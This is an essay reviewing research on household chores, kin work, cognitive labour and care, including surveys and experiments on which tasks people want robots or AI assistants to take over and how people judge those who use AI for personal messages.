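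Later evidence suggests that appliances were part of the reason more married women took jobs. *Number of working women increased due to appliance ownership* (2011), from the University of Notre Dame, summarises research on the 1960s by the economist Steven Lugauer and colleagues. In that decade the share of married women in work rose from 33 to 43 percent, and the share of households with a washer, dryer and freezer rose from 11 to 28 percent. Single women's employment hardly changed. Using census data, the researchers concluded that appliances had drawn married women into jobs. But Munro used the same method and got the same result for televisions in Brazil, so the Chinese rebate programme remains the better evidence.

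Lugauer presented the American finding as a correction to Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, but he also made two points that Cowan would mostly have agreed with. He said it wasn't clear that women spent less time on housework, and he compared appliances to faster cars and planes, which people use to travel further.

### Robot vacuums

Sometimes a machine brings more people into a chore. Vacuuming was traditionally women's work, but *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which men and children began to take on cleaning roles after their homes acquired robot vacuums. A likely reason is that a robot vacuum adds device setup to the job, and men more often configure digital devices at home. The cast-iron stove had the opposite effect because it removed the part of the work that men used to do.

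Ray and colleagues add that this kind of equality may reinforce a stereotype about who is good with technology. It would also matter whether the new helpers kept it up after the robot's novelty wore off. And dividing up a chore is different from doing it together. A father who starts the robot from his phone on the train home has taken over some of the vacuuming, but he hasn't spent time with his family by doing so.

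## Which chores do people want to hand over?

Time diaries record how long people spend on a chore but not whether they mind doing it. The American Time Use Survey, the US government's national diary survey, has sometimes included a well-being module with questions about this. An interviewer telephones one person from each sampled household and lists everything they did the day before. A computer then picks three of those activities at random, excluding sleeping, grooming and anything shorter than five minutes. For each one, the person rates from 0 to 6 how happy, sad, tired and stressed they felt, how much pain they were in, and how meaningful the activity was. They also report whether they were interacting with anyone. The module ran in 2010, 2012 and 2013 and for ten months of 2021, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Well‐Being Module Microdata Files*.

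For *The Sociology of Housework* (1974), an early interview study, Ann Oakley asked 40 London housewives how they felt about their work, at a time when few sociologists regarded it as work. Twenty-eight were dissatisfied. They valued being their own boss but disliked most of the tasks, and both working-class and middle-class women could find the work monotonous, lonely and endless. The loneliness fits Cowan's account of housewives losing their helpers. Working-class women were more likely to say they were happy being housewives, which Oakley attributed to a wish to give the socially acceptable answer. Questions about a particular hour probably get fewer such answers, since a woman can admit that yesterday's ironing was dull without judging her life.

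Diary scores have a different bias, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2014) illustrates with two shoppers. One doesn't mind shopping and goes twice as often as the other, who dislikes it. A survey about a single day is twice as likely to record the first person shopping, so the average score for shopping gives more weight to people who like it. The same must be true of cooking. The Nolans, who live mostly on takeaways, would be recorded cooking far less often than the Hartes.

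### Time spent and enjoyment

Ray and colleagues used the 2021 scores to investigate why people want robots to do some chores more than others. Their data on robots came from a separate survey, in which 1,949 online workers rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do various tasks. Each person rated 50 of about 2,000 tasks, so a typical task got around 50 ratings. They sorted the tasks into the diary survey's broader activities, such as laundry or interior cleaning. They then ranked these activities by how much people wanted a robot to do them, and compared that ranking with rankings by time spent and by each of the six feelings.

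To compare two rankings they used Spearman's rho, written ρ:

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of activities and *d* is the difference between an activity's places in the two lists. Identical lists give 1, reversed lists give −1, and unrelated lists give a value near 0. Suppose people most want a robot for scrubbing the bath, then laundry, then gardening, then cooking. Suppose also that they are happiest when cooking, then gardening, then scrubbing the bath, then doing laundry. The differences are 2 for the bath, 2 for laundry, 1 for gardening and 3 for cooking. Their squares add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8.

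The real relationships were much weaker. An asterisk marks a result that would turn up less than one time in 20 if the two lists were unrelated:

| Wanting a robot, compared with | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| Happiness | −0.36* | −0.27 | −0.36* |
| Pain | 0.30* | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Meaning | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.32* | 0.02 |
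| Tiredness | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Sadness | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 |

People wanted robots for activities that made them less happy and caused them more pain, but happiness accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the robot ranking (ρ = −0.36). Some of the smaller findings may also be due to chance. Ray and colleagues calculated 42 of these correlations, including those for three income groups, and about two would be statistically significant by chance even if no real relationships existed. The result for women and stress looks especially doubtful. If stress drove women's wishes, you would expect women to want robots more than men do for the activities they find more stressful than men do, but there was no such pattern (ρ = 0.00).

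The lack of a link between how long an activity takes and whether people want a robot to do it is surprising, since manufacturers have long sold appliances as time-savers, but it depends on an odd measure of time. Ray and colleagues averaged the time spent on each activity over the whole population, including everyone who didn't do it that day. Golf takes nearly three hours on a day when someone plays, but averages about a minute per person. The ranking by time therefore largely reflects how many people do an activity, and it can't show whether someone who spends every Saturday afternoon gardening wants a robot for that reason.

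Cooking came last of the 20 household activities in the ranking of what people want robots to do, although people spend more time on it than on any of the others. Farm wives in the 1920s named cooking as their favourite chore. Clearing up after meals ranked high for robots but only 18th for happiness.

Men and women also differed on which chores a robot should take. Men ranked laundry and sewing higher than women did, while women ranked repairs and lawn care higher. In general, men were keener than women to automate chores that women spent more time on. Ray and colleagues suggest that people may want someone or something else to do the jobs they spend less time on. People who do a job regularly may also have found something to like in it, or those who can't stand it may have already left it to their spouse.

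The people who rated the robots weren't the ones who kept the diaries, so this comparison can only be made between activities. It can't show whether the people who hate ironing are the same people who want an ironing robot. The categories are also broad, and interior cleaning includes both changing the sheets and mopping the floor. The ranks don't show how large the gaps between activities are, so the first may be far ahead of the second or barely ahead of it.

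The weak result for meaning is particularly hard to interpret because the survey lets people decide what "meaningful" means. One person may score an hour of laundry by its usefulness, while another scores it by how much she cares about the family who wear the clothes. The survey question about whether the person was interacting with anyone is more promising for studying relational value, but Ray and colleagues didn't use it. Their results are evidence about intrinsic value and don't show whether people hold on to chores that bring them company.

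### Tasks for an AI agent

Wheeler and colleagues could compare each person's wishes with their worries because every respondent answered every question. Between April and July 2026, 289 American adults each read nine task descriptions, one drawn at random from the five in each area of life. They rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Of the 2,601 answers, 15 percent were "all" and 16 percent were "none".

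Travel and communication had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. A high score for communication sounds ominous for anyone worried about grandsons and grandmothers, but the tasks behind it are mostly office work and errands:

| Area | Average (0–4) | The five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking trips, tracking lost baggage, making packing lists, planning commutes, finding restaurants |
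| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translating, summarising conversations, scheduling appointments, dealing with customer service |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting heating and lighting, planning repairs, checking for hazards, choosing films and music |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Designing games, making illustrations, editing videos, writing, researching ideas |

None of the communication tasks involves calling someone to chat. Drafting messages could include a note to a friend, but the description didn't specify a recipient. The grandson's refill would fit well with the appointments and customer service calls, but a respondent would have pictured a pharmacy's phone menu rather than a grandmother. Each task drew only about 58 answers, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare tasks. The high average is therefore good evidence that people would like an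 AI to deal with companies and clinics, but very little evidence about personal contact.

The survey was about software, so its household tasks don't include cleaning, laundry or washing up. Finding a recipe is also a different task from cooking it. The survey therefore can't confirm or contradict the robot ranking.

Wheeler and colleagues used a regression to examine what was associated with wanting more automation. They asked people how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could do the task. Each extra point of worry, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.077 points less automation, on a scale of 0 to 4. Someone who was extremely worried therefore wanted about 0.3 points less than someone who wasn't worried at all, a modest difference. Trust in the AI had about six times the effect per point.

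Respondents' answers about the well-being of people they cared about made no detectable difference to how much they wanted to automate a task. This may be because the question was about the task itself, not about what would happen if an AI took it over. A woman who knows that her father depends on his medication might want an agent to handle the refill because it never forgets, or she might insist on doing it herself because he likes to hear from her. If both kinds of people answered the survey, their opposite preferences could cancel out.

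Adjusting for trust could also hide an effect. Suppose this woman doesn't trust an AI with her father's medicines because she loves him and her standards are high. The regression would count her reluctance entirely as distrust, even though the distrust comes from her concern for him. The same adjustment may have shrunk the estimate for lost fulfilment. The survey also asked people with experience of a task how they felt about doing it, which is the nearest thing to a happiness score, but the regression didn't include their answers.

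The tasks were also hypothetical, and the respondents had all used AI before, and most liked it. When they described in their own words how they would want an AI to do a task, about two-thirds of the usable answers described an AI that helps or works alongside them, nearly half described one that does the job itself, and a quarter described both. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This arrangement lets the user catch errors such as a wrong date, but it doesn't restore any contact with other people that the task used to provide.

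### Paying someone else to do it

People may misjudge how handing over a chore will affect them, and experiments can test this. In the best-known one, published in 2017, Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars on each of two weekends. On one weekend, participants spent the money on something that would save them time. On the other, they bought an object for themselves, such as polo shirts or wine (Michigan Public, 2017). The researchers telephoned after each purchase to ask about their mood. Participants reported better moods and less stress after buying time than after buying an object.

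Dunn gave mowing the lawn and cleaning the bathroom as examples of what people could pay to avoid. The experiment compared paying for services like these with buying things like a polo shirt. It shows that buying time was a better use of the money, but not that people are happier when someone else does their chores than when they do them themselves. Participants also chose what to hand over, so they could keep the tasks they enjoyed. Someone who loved gardening, for example, could keep doing it and pay for a taxi instead.

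The same team's surveys found that people who paid for help with tasks they disliked were more satisfied with their lives. A much larger survey suggests that the difference is small. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, analysed answers from 15,545 Americans who had applied for a loan with a financial technology company. Nearly half said they spent money in a typical month mainly to get free time, and they were slightly happier than those who didn't. A randomly chosen person from the first group would be happier than one from the second about 53 times in 100. Within each income bracket, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. The question covered taxis and closer grocery shops as well as housework. Happier people may also be more willing to spend money on themselves.

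A bigger experiment found no advantage from time-saving vouchers. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, studied 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a very poor settlement in Nairobi, where women typically did 36 hours of unpaid work a week on top of their jobs. For three weeks, one group received vouchers for prepared meals or laundry, a second received the same value in cash, and a third received neither. The women who got vouchers reported a much lighter load of unpaid work, but by the end all three groups had become happier and less stressed by similar amounts. After adjusting for initial happiness, the data were 41 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did.

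There are several possible reasons. The third group also benefited, since payment for answering the study's questionnaires raised their incomes by about 14 percent. Women with vouchers had to fetch the meals and carry the laundry there and back. Three weeks may also have been too short. Whillans and West acknowledge that saving time may not be the most urgent use of money for women earning one or two dollars a day.

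In a secondary result, the vouchers did not help the women who most disliked cooking and laundry more than they helped the others. They should have if the benefit comes from escaping disliked tasks. Women in a pilot study had said that these tasks were unenjoyable, so perhaps most women in the main study felt the same and differed too little for an effect to be detected. Another possibility is that it helps to choose the chore yourself, as people did in Vancouver. In Kibera the researchers chose after asking local women, but some women in the study may not have wanted the service they were offered. This second explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including income.

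The reason for buying time may also affect how happy it makes people. *To Do or Not to Do?* (Ku, Jung and colleagues, 2023) reported three studies in which time-saving purchases brought more happiness when people had a "promotion" reason (roughly, to gain something good) than when they had a "prevention" reason (to avoid something bad). This is in slight tension with the robot ranking, in which people seemed keenest to avoid what they disliked. The paper is a conference abstract, and the Kenyan evidence doesn't clearly support its finding, since women who used their free hours to socialise or do more paid work didn't benefit more from the vouchers.

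People seldom pay to save time, even when they can afford it. In one study, only 2 percent of working parents in Canada said they would spend an unexpected $100 on saving time. Whillans and West think that many people undervalue their time, and the Vancouver result gives this view some support. But a few of those parents may have had no chore they wanted to hand over at that price. Purchase records can't show whether someone who doesn't pay for a cleaner is making a mistake, has a tight budget, or prefers to do the cleaning.

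### Burden or pleasure?

An average describes a chore fairly well when nearly everyone feels the same about it. Few people would object to handing over the washing-up, for example. For other tasks, people want opposite things. In the survey of AI tasks, 17 percent of answers about personal finance were from people who wanted the AI to do the whole job, and 19 percent were from people who wanted it to do none of it. Some of that split must come from the tasks themselves, which ranged from cancelling subscriptions to managing a budget, but probably not all of it. Cooking's last place in the robot ranking is also an average over people who love to cook and people who would gladly never do it again.

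A person's feelings about a chore can also depend on how they do it. In a Taiwanese survey, *What Type of Housework Happiness Do You Prefer?*, only 3 percent of respondents said they never got any happiness from household chores. The researchers added that this doesn't mean the other 97 percent enjoy housework. Nearly 60 percent were happier doing it when they could turn it into something engaging. Someone might resent cooking for hungry children on a weeknight but look forward to cooking on a free Saturday. The American diaries can't show this because each person describes a single day.

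The fact that people want to be rid of a task doesn't prove that it has no value to them, either. When Ray and colleagues compared low-income people with everyone else, the activities that the low-income group was relatively keen to automate tended to be ones it found relatively meaningful. The result is borderline and again combines answers from different people. But it is plausible, because a mother with two jobs may want help with cooking when she is exhausted, even though feeding her children means a great deal to her. A system that learned only from her request for help would detect her tiredness but not how much the task means to her.

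## In what sense is housework care?

For an exhausted mother who wants help with dinner, cooking is both work and a way of looking after her children. Sociologists and anthropologists began to study this overlap closely in the 1980s. Like Reid, they wanted people to notice unpaid work, but they used long interviews, and much of what they heard was about relationships.

### Who sends the Christmas cards?

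While collecting life histories from Italian-Americans in Northern California, the anthropologist Micaela di Leonardo noticed that the women kept relatives in different households in touch with one another, in addition to doing housework, child care and their paid jobs. Nobody had named this work, and di Leonardo called it kin work in *The Female World of Cards and Holidays* (1987). It includes calls, visits, presents, cards and holiday dinners, and the thinking behind them, such as deciding which relatives to neglect.

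Families noticed kin work most when it stopped. Al Bertini lost his mother in early adolescence. His family still tried to celebrate holidays, he recalled, "but it just didn't materialize". When he and his wife separated, he and his son Jim saw much less of their relatives. Then Jim and his girlfriend, Jane Bateman, moved in with him, and the couple began inviting relatives for the holidays. Jane planned and cooked the dinners by herself.

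A death or a separation changes much more than who writes the cards, so the first two episodes don't prove much. Jane's arrival is better evidence, because the relatives had been there all along and came once somebody invited them.

The women also knew more about the family, often including their husbands' side. Nick Meraviglia told di Leonardo that his mother had a sister and a brother. "Two sisters!" said his wife, Pina, and named them. Pina presumably knew this because she kept up with them. Someone who hands the birthdays and presents to an assistant might stop learning such things, though people can also fail to learn them without an assistant, as Nick did.

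Kin work wasn't purely generous either. Cetta Longhinotti regarded the family Christmas dinner as hers. When her daughter-in-law insisted on hosting it one year, Cetta went, but still cooked her own big dinner the next day. Di Leonardo thought the two women were competing partly over who would be at the centre of the family and whom the children would later feel indebted to. She doubted that Cetta's efforts would succeed. Cetta had nursed her own mother through her last years, but seemed unlikely to get the same care from her children. A relative who offered to take over Christmas might think of it as a kindness, but Cetta might well not see it that way.

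Di Leonardo thought it was harder to hire someone for kin work than for housework. Affluent women could pay to avoid some of it, but they still had to agree with their female relatives on who would host which holiday, and they still felt guilty when they fell short. An AI assistant that remembers birthdays, chooses presents and drafts notes comes much closer to the hired help these families couldn't get.

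### Dinner, and the planning behind it

The sociologist Marjorie DeVault made a related argument about meals in *Feeding the Family* (1991). She drew on interviews from 1982 and 1983 with people in a varied group of American households, and described the effort and skill that go into shopping, cooking and serving. She argued that a family's "reality is constructed from day to day through activities like eating together", a passage quoted in *Myths of the family meal*.

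Reid classed cooking as production and eating as consumption. In DeVault's account, the cook also has to get several people with different tastes and timetables to act as a family at the meal. A delivery service can supply the food, but someone still has to choose something everyone will eat and call them to the table.

Much of this work happens in the cook's head, where a time diary can't record it. A woman who plans dinner while writing a work email will put down the email. To get at such thinking, Daminger (2019), in *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, interviewed 70 parents of young children, who made up 35 couples. Each of them first wrote down every decision they made in 24 hours that wasn't about their job. Daminger found the same four activities over and over, and together they make up what she calls cognitive labour. She illustrated them in Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples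 Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* with a mother called Chelsea:

| Part of the work | What Chelsea did | Who tended to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating a need | Noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each morning | Women |
| Identifying options | Asked other parents online, then compared clocks that turn green when a child may get up | More often split or shared |
| Deciding | Chose a more expensive clock that she could program from her phone | Both together |
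| Monitoring the result | Watched whether he now stayed in bed | Women |

In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall. When couples chose a daycare centre, for example, both parents could explain the choice, but the mother had nearly always started the search and drawn up the shortlist, then invited her husband to tour the finalists. Daminger points out that deciding lets people get what they want, while anticipating is hard to schedule and invisible to others. Her respondents were all college-educated, and most were white or Asian. But Weeks and Ruppanner (2024) cite several later studies that also found women doing more, and Daminger's research had grown to more than 170 interviews by the time her book came out (Silverberg, 2025, *Sociologist Allison Daminger ’12 Researched Mental Workload in Family Life*).

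The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research about cognitive labor by Allison Daminger featured in ABC news* (2026) quotes a definition of cognitive labour that covers both what the family needs and "what it owes to others". The latter includes a good deal of kin work. For example, someone has to remember that an aunt is having an operation before anyone can ring her.

### Who adjusts the air conditioner?

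Even using a light switch can involve this kind of attention. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families who owned home devices they considered smart, and interviewed 23 parents and 23 children about how they used energy and water. Every family believed in not wasting energy, but what counted as waste depended on who needed what, not just on how much energy was used. Stephanie (the names are English pseudonyms) left the living-room television on at night because her son was afraid of the dark and slept better when he could tell that his family was nearby. Jessica kept the stairs lit when her mother-in-law came to stay.

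Ten of the fathers had put the air conditioners in their children's bedrooms on automatic schedules. Brandon set one up for his daughter, Emma, but she didn't fall asleep at the same time every night, so his wife, Ashley, waited until Emma was asleep to turn on the shut-off timer by hand. If she forgot, Brandon would find the air conditioner running in the morning and send her a reminder. When the air conditioner shut off at its fixed time in Jessica's home, her daughter would wake and start crying within five minutes, so Jessica changed the settings to suit her. Even with the schedules, the mothers still had to notice whether the child was asleep, too hot or upset.

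Hong and colleagues report that fathers more often configured the devices, while mothers more often gave the reminders and made the adjustments, but they don't say in how many families. The families they studied were fairly well off, mostly from northern Taiwan, and all headed by heterosexual couples. *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025), a review of research on AI in the home, describes more encouraging cases. In many of the households in one smart-home study, everyone who wanted control of the devices had it. In other research, people discussed whether vacuuming was a man's or a woman's job, then gave their robot vacuum a gender to match their new view of the job, for instance through its name.

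Not all of this care was enjoyable. Ashley found her own nagging annoying. Melissa, a mother of two, said that reminding children went on all day, and asked, "Isn't that just what mothers do?" When Samantha asked her son Noah whether a robot would be more effective at reminding than she was, he said yes, "because it is not a person". She took him to mean that a robot wouldn't nag. Giving the reminders to a robot might reduce Samantha and Noah's contact but leave them on better terms.

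Hong and colleagues argue that automating a chore could still deprive children of what it teaches. A light that switches itself off saves as much electricity as one a child remembers to switch off, but the child learns nothing about thrift. Children also adopted the household's rules and applied them to adults. Mia, who was known at home for policing the air conditioning, noticed one morning that her father had left a pan on a lit stove all night. This single case can't show that growing up in an automated home makes children less watchful.

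### "They say it is love"

Feminists have long distrusted talk of housework as love. Silvia Federici's pamphlet *Wages Against Housework* (1975) opens, "They say it is love. We say it is unwaged work." These critics object that if a chore expresses love, a woman who stops doing it seems to have stopped loving, so it is hard for her to refuse or even complain. Treating the chore as love also implies that she is owed no wage or pension for the hours it takes, since people aren't paid for love.

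People also apply the idea unevenly. Di Leonardo quotes a letter to the advice columnist Ann Landers from a woman whose husband was a much better writer than she was. He expected her to write to his whole family, but would have "blown a gasket" if she had asked him to write to hers. If letters to his relatives were simply an expression of love, he was the obvious person to write them.

The research above supports much of this. Cetta was working full-time and visiting her elderly mother every weekend, yet she sounded apologetic that she hadn't had her grown children over for six months. DeVault showed that feeding a family can become oppressive, and *Gender and Food* cites her on women who cook to please their husbands and put their own wishes second. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Cognitive Contradictions That Shape Who Runs the Household*, Daminger describes men who struggled to anticipate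 problems at home but did well in jobs that required the same skills, so men's lack of ability doesn't explain the division of work.

Praise for cooking can be unwelcome to people who have no choice about it. Pacific Standard's *The Limits of Home Cooking* reviews research in which Bowen, Brenton and Elliott interviewed more than 150 mothers and grandmothers in North Carolina, most of them on low incomes. The mothers already cooked dinner about five nights a week, partly because it was cheaper. Writing for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers criticised a food writer who wanted people to see cooking "as a joy rather than as a burden" for overlooking how little time and money many of these women had.

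The objection applies to AI assistants too. An assistant designed to protect relational value would find much of it in cards, calls and family dinners, which are mostly women's work. It might therefore encourage women to keep doing these jobs while taking over chores their husbands do. The advertisers Cowan describes made a similar appeal when they sold laundry soap as a way of showing love.

Daminger accepts the history behind this objection. In her newsletter, she describes people who sneer at shop-bought birthday cakes and feel that calling care "work" demeans it. She replies that care work "is both care and work", and that people need to keep both truths in mind. Her reply is sound, because the objection is about who does the work and on what terms, and doesn't show that the work has no relational value. Al Bertini missed the holidays his mother used to arrange, and he would have missed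 them just as much if his father had arranged them. If the work matters that much, men have a reason to do some of it, as the grandson in the pharmacy errand already does.

The best arrangement might be for a husband to take over the cards to his own family, but he may not agree to do it. An assistant can relieve his wife tonight even if he doesn't. It would be hard to tell her to refuse that relief for the sake of relationships he isn't helping to maintain.

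### Paying someone to care

Wealthy families have long faced a version of this choice. In *The Outsourced Self* (2012), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild wrote about Americans who hire dating coaches, party planners and paid companions. She met a "wantologist", who helps clients work out what they want. One client thought she wanted a bigger house. After some questions, she realised that she wanted to feel peaceful, and she filled a small room in her existing house with ferns and a fountain.

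Hochschild worries that buying such services can detach people from their own lives. Her argument depends on three claims: that much of the value of something like a birthday party comes from the effort and small exchanges of putting it on, that people who buy the party focus mainly on how it turns out, and that they gradually lose confidence that they could do it themselves. Her argument would be weaker if buyers were at least as involved with their families as before because they hired help with the parts they disliked and spent the time together. Her own example is ambiguous, since the woman with the ferns seems to have understood herself better after paying for advice.

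The sociologist Viviana Zelizer doubts that money by itself damages intimate relationships. In *The Purchase of Intimacy* (2005), she criticised the view that money and intimacy spoil each other whenever they meet, which she called "hostile worlds". Parents pay nannies and give their children pocket money, and most of these relationships survive. Zelizer thinks this is because people work to match the payment to the relationship. A grandmother who minds the children every Tuesday might be offended by an hourly wage but pleased if her daughter paid for a holiday.

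Zelizer assumes that a payment has no fixed meaning, and that both sides have enough freedom and skill to settle what it means between them. Cases where payment changes a relationship against people's wishes would count against her argument. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, some Israeli day-care centres fined parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time, and they kept coming late after the fines ended. Zelizer could answer that a fine was a poor match for that relationship. But if every failure counts as a poor match, it is hard to say what evidence would show her to be wrong.

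Evidence from paid carers gives her some support. The sociologist Allison Pugh spent five years observing and talking to more than 100 people, including teachers, counsellors and the engineers who automate such work. In an essay for Time, she uses the term "connective labor" for the work of seeing another person clearly and making them feel seen. Bert, a school principal, told her that children don't really take in a lesson until they feel seen by the person teaching it. Pamela became a teacher because one of her own teachers had taken the trouble to find out why she had stopped speaking. They are paid for this work, and nothing in Pugh's account suggests that the pay makes it less sincere.

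A shortage of time seems to do more harm than the money. Jenna, a paediatrician, said she avoided inviting patients to open up because she had so many others to see. Some people may also get less of this care than others. *The Physical and Emotional Contours of Feeding Labor*, a study of school cafeteria workers, found a nurturing style in schools where the pupils were young, white and middle-class, and more "tough love" or brisk efficiency elsewhere.

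None of this carries over easily to software. A nanny gets to know the child, and she and the parents can work out what they are to each other, which is the process Zelizer describes. When the grandson's assistant rings the pharmacy, nobody new enters the grandmother's life. Pugh goes further and says there can be no human relationship when one side is a machine, however good the AI is. This is close to true by definition, and it leaves open whether people lose much when they get attention from a machine. Pugh mentions a journalist who asked ChatGPT about his habit of being too critical and said he felt "really seen" by its reply. She also mainly interviewed people who provide or organise care, so her interviews are better evidence of what the work means to them than of what it does for the people they look after.

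### Robots in a Japanese care home

Care homes have tried giving some of the work to machines. The anthropologist James Wright spent several months in a Japanese home for older people while its staff tested three robots, and described the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). A robot called Hug lifted residents out of bed. Paro, a furry robot seal, was meant to soothe them. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions.

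The care workers soon stopped using Hug. Wheeling it from room to room took time, and they valued the touch and talk that came with lifting someone by hand. One resident grew so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and another tried to take its fur off, so the staff had to keep watch. When Pepper ran the exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions so that the residents would join in. Overall, the robots gave the staff more work, because the staff had to move, clean, start up and supervise them. Some of the time they spent on this had previously gone to the residents.

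This was one home, and the robots were much less capable than the AI systems of 2026, so it can't show that machines will always make work for carers. But families with newer devices have described similar burdens. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) that the devices helped only while parents kept configuring and repairing them and translating the child's wishes into commands. That study relied on just five interviews and a set of social media posts.

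Suppose engineers solved these problems and a robot could lift, feed and comfort people perfectly well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that human carers might still lose something. In her view, people learn empathy and patience partly by looking after someone who needs them, and they find out what it is to depend on others and have others depend on them. If machines did all the caring, fewer people would learn these things.

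Vallor didn't want carers to struggle without help. An exhausted daughter who resents her father is unlikely to become more empathetic, and a machine that let her sleep might make her a better carer. Vallor's argument would be weaker if people learned the same things just as well through, say, friendship or teaching. It can also sound like the old consolation offered to women, that caring is good for the soul. But if Vallor is right, the men who left the caring to their wives and sisters missed something valuable, which is a reason to share the work.

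### Helper or manager?

Daminger proposes that AI should do part of the work. In many couples, she says, one partner is the Manager, who decides what is worth doing and to what standard, and the other is the Helper, who does particular jobs when asked. She thinks AI could be "the best Helper ever", since it won't sulk or forget an instruction. But she doesn't think it can become the Manager without destroying something human in the work.

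One of Daminger's reasons is practical. She likes to have no meetings before 11, except sometimes with colleagues abroad, and she wants to go for a run when the rain stops suddenly. Teaching an assistant these preferences and keeping it up to date would be another form of cognitive labour. This reason may not last, because an agent with access to her calendar and the weather forecast could probably learn when she likes to run. Her deeper reason is that managing a household depends on being attuned to a child's emotions and a spouse's sensitivities, and on a shared sense of what makes life worth living. She regards that as care, and she thinks no machine can replicate it.

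Daminger's proposal is hard to reconcile with her findings. In her interviews, the most draining parts of the work were anticipating and monitoring, which are the Manager's jobs and fell mostly to women. An AI that only helped would take over the searching and comparing, which couples already shared more evenly. Altman and Humberd (2023) are more hopeful, and emphasise that AI could lighten the mental load of managing household tasks. Even Daminger has suggested that institutions could relieve parents of some anticipation by reminding them when a check-up is due.

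So perhaps only part of the Manager's job is care. Someone can know that a child's check-up is due in March without loving him, but probably only someone close to him would notice that he has gone quiet. These two kinds of noticing are hard to separate in practice because parents often do both at once. A mother who no longer has to remember to buy her son winter clothes in the right size may have more attention to spare for him, or she may look at him a little less because she has stopped checking whether his sleeves are too short.

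## How do people react when an assistant does a personal task?

Psychologists have begun to test whether the people who receive care share Daminger's doubts about leaving it to a machine. They have mostly studied letters, cards and messages, which are a large part of kin work. In a typical experiment, participants read about someone who wrote a birthday message with or without an AI's help, then say what they think of that person.

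### Love letters and recipes

Claessens and colleagues asked nearly 4,000 people in the UK to judge imaginary AI users. Some of the users had practical tasks, such as writing computer code, a daily schedule or a dinner recipe. Others had what the researchers call socio-relational tasks, such as writing a love letter, an apology or their wedding vows. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* also lists a marriage proposal and planning a city tour for a friend among the tasks. The researchers varied how much the person left to the AI and whether they admitted using it.

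Participants generally thought less of people who used AI, especially for socio-relational tasks. They saw someone who used it for a personal message as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. They also thought less of the work itself. Claessens and colleagues attribute this to reduced effort, which makes the person appear to care less about the task and makes the result seem less their own.

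People can think less of someone who uses AI for a personal task, even when that person uses it carefully and openly. Gonzales, in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, describes a study in which participants rated a person who used AI only for ideas and feedback, copied nothing word for word, and was open about it. When the task was a love letter, vows or an apology, participants rated this person as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who used no AI. Using AI in the same way for code or a recipe did not lower ratings of morality or warmth, although participants still thought the person had made less effort.

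Vows and love letters are extreme cases that most people rarely write. Apologies are more common, and a little help with them may do no harm. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people rated an apology as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects. But a participant quoted in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) would doubt an apology if the writer had used AI "even just a little". One remark is weaker evidence than an experiment, and people probably start to object somewhere between fixing a writer's spelling and suggesting what to write.

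### What may a friend get help with?

A smaller survey covered more ordinary tasks. Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, drew up a list of 25 things that friends do for each other and showed three of them to each of 114 Americans. For each activity, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it was that a close friend did it out of sincere effort. They also rated how much they would object if the friend got help from an AI, or from people in an online community such as Reddit. Some of the average scores were:

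| Activity | Importance of sincere effort | Objection to help from people online | Objection to help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a news story | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Writing you a song | 5.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Recommending jobs that suit your skills | 6.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Choosing your birthday present | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Writing your birthday card | 4.8 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Writing supportive messages when you need them | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
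| Recommending a romantic partner | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Between 10 and 16 people rated each activity, so the individual scores are rough. It may be chance that people minded help with a birthday card more than help with a song. Across all 338 sets of answers, Wei and colleagues estimated this relationship:

*objection to AI help = 1.00 + 0.25 × (importance of sincere effort) + 0.31 × (subjectivity)*

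Subjectivity means how far an activity depends on feeling and personal opinion rather than facts and rules. People who rated sincere effort two points higher tended to object half a point more to the use of AI. The tendency is real but weak, and the ratings for sincere effort and subjectivity together account for only about 11 percent of the differences in people's answers. One reason is that a task can express care even when people mostly want its result. For example, people thought it very important that a friend be sincere when writing them a job recommendation, but they didn't much mind the friend using AI, presumably because they wanted to get a good job.

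### Help from another person

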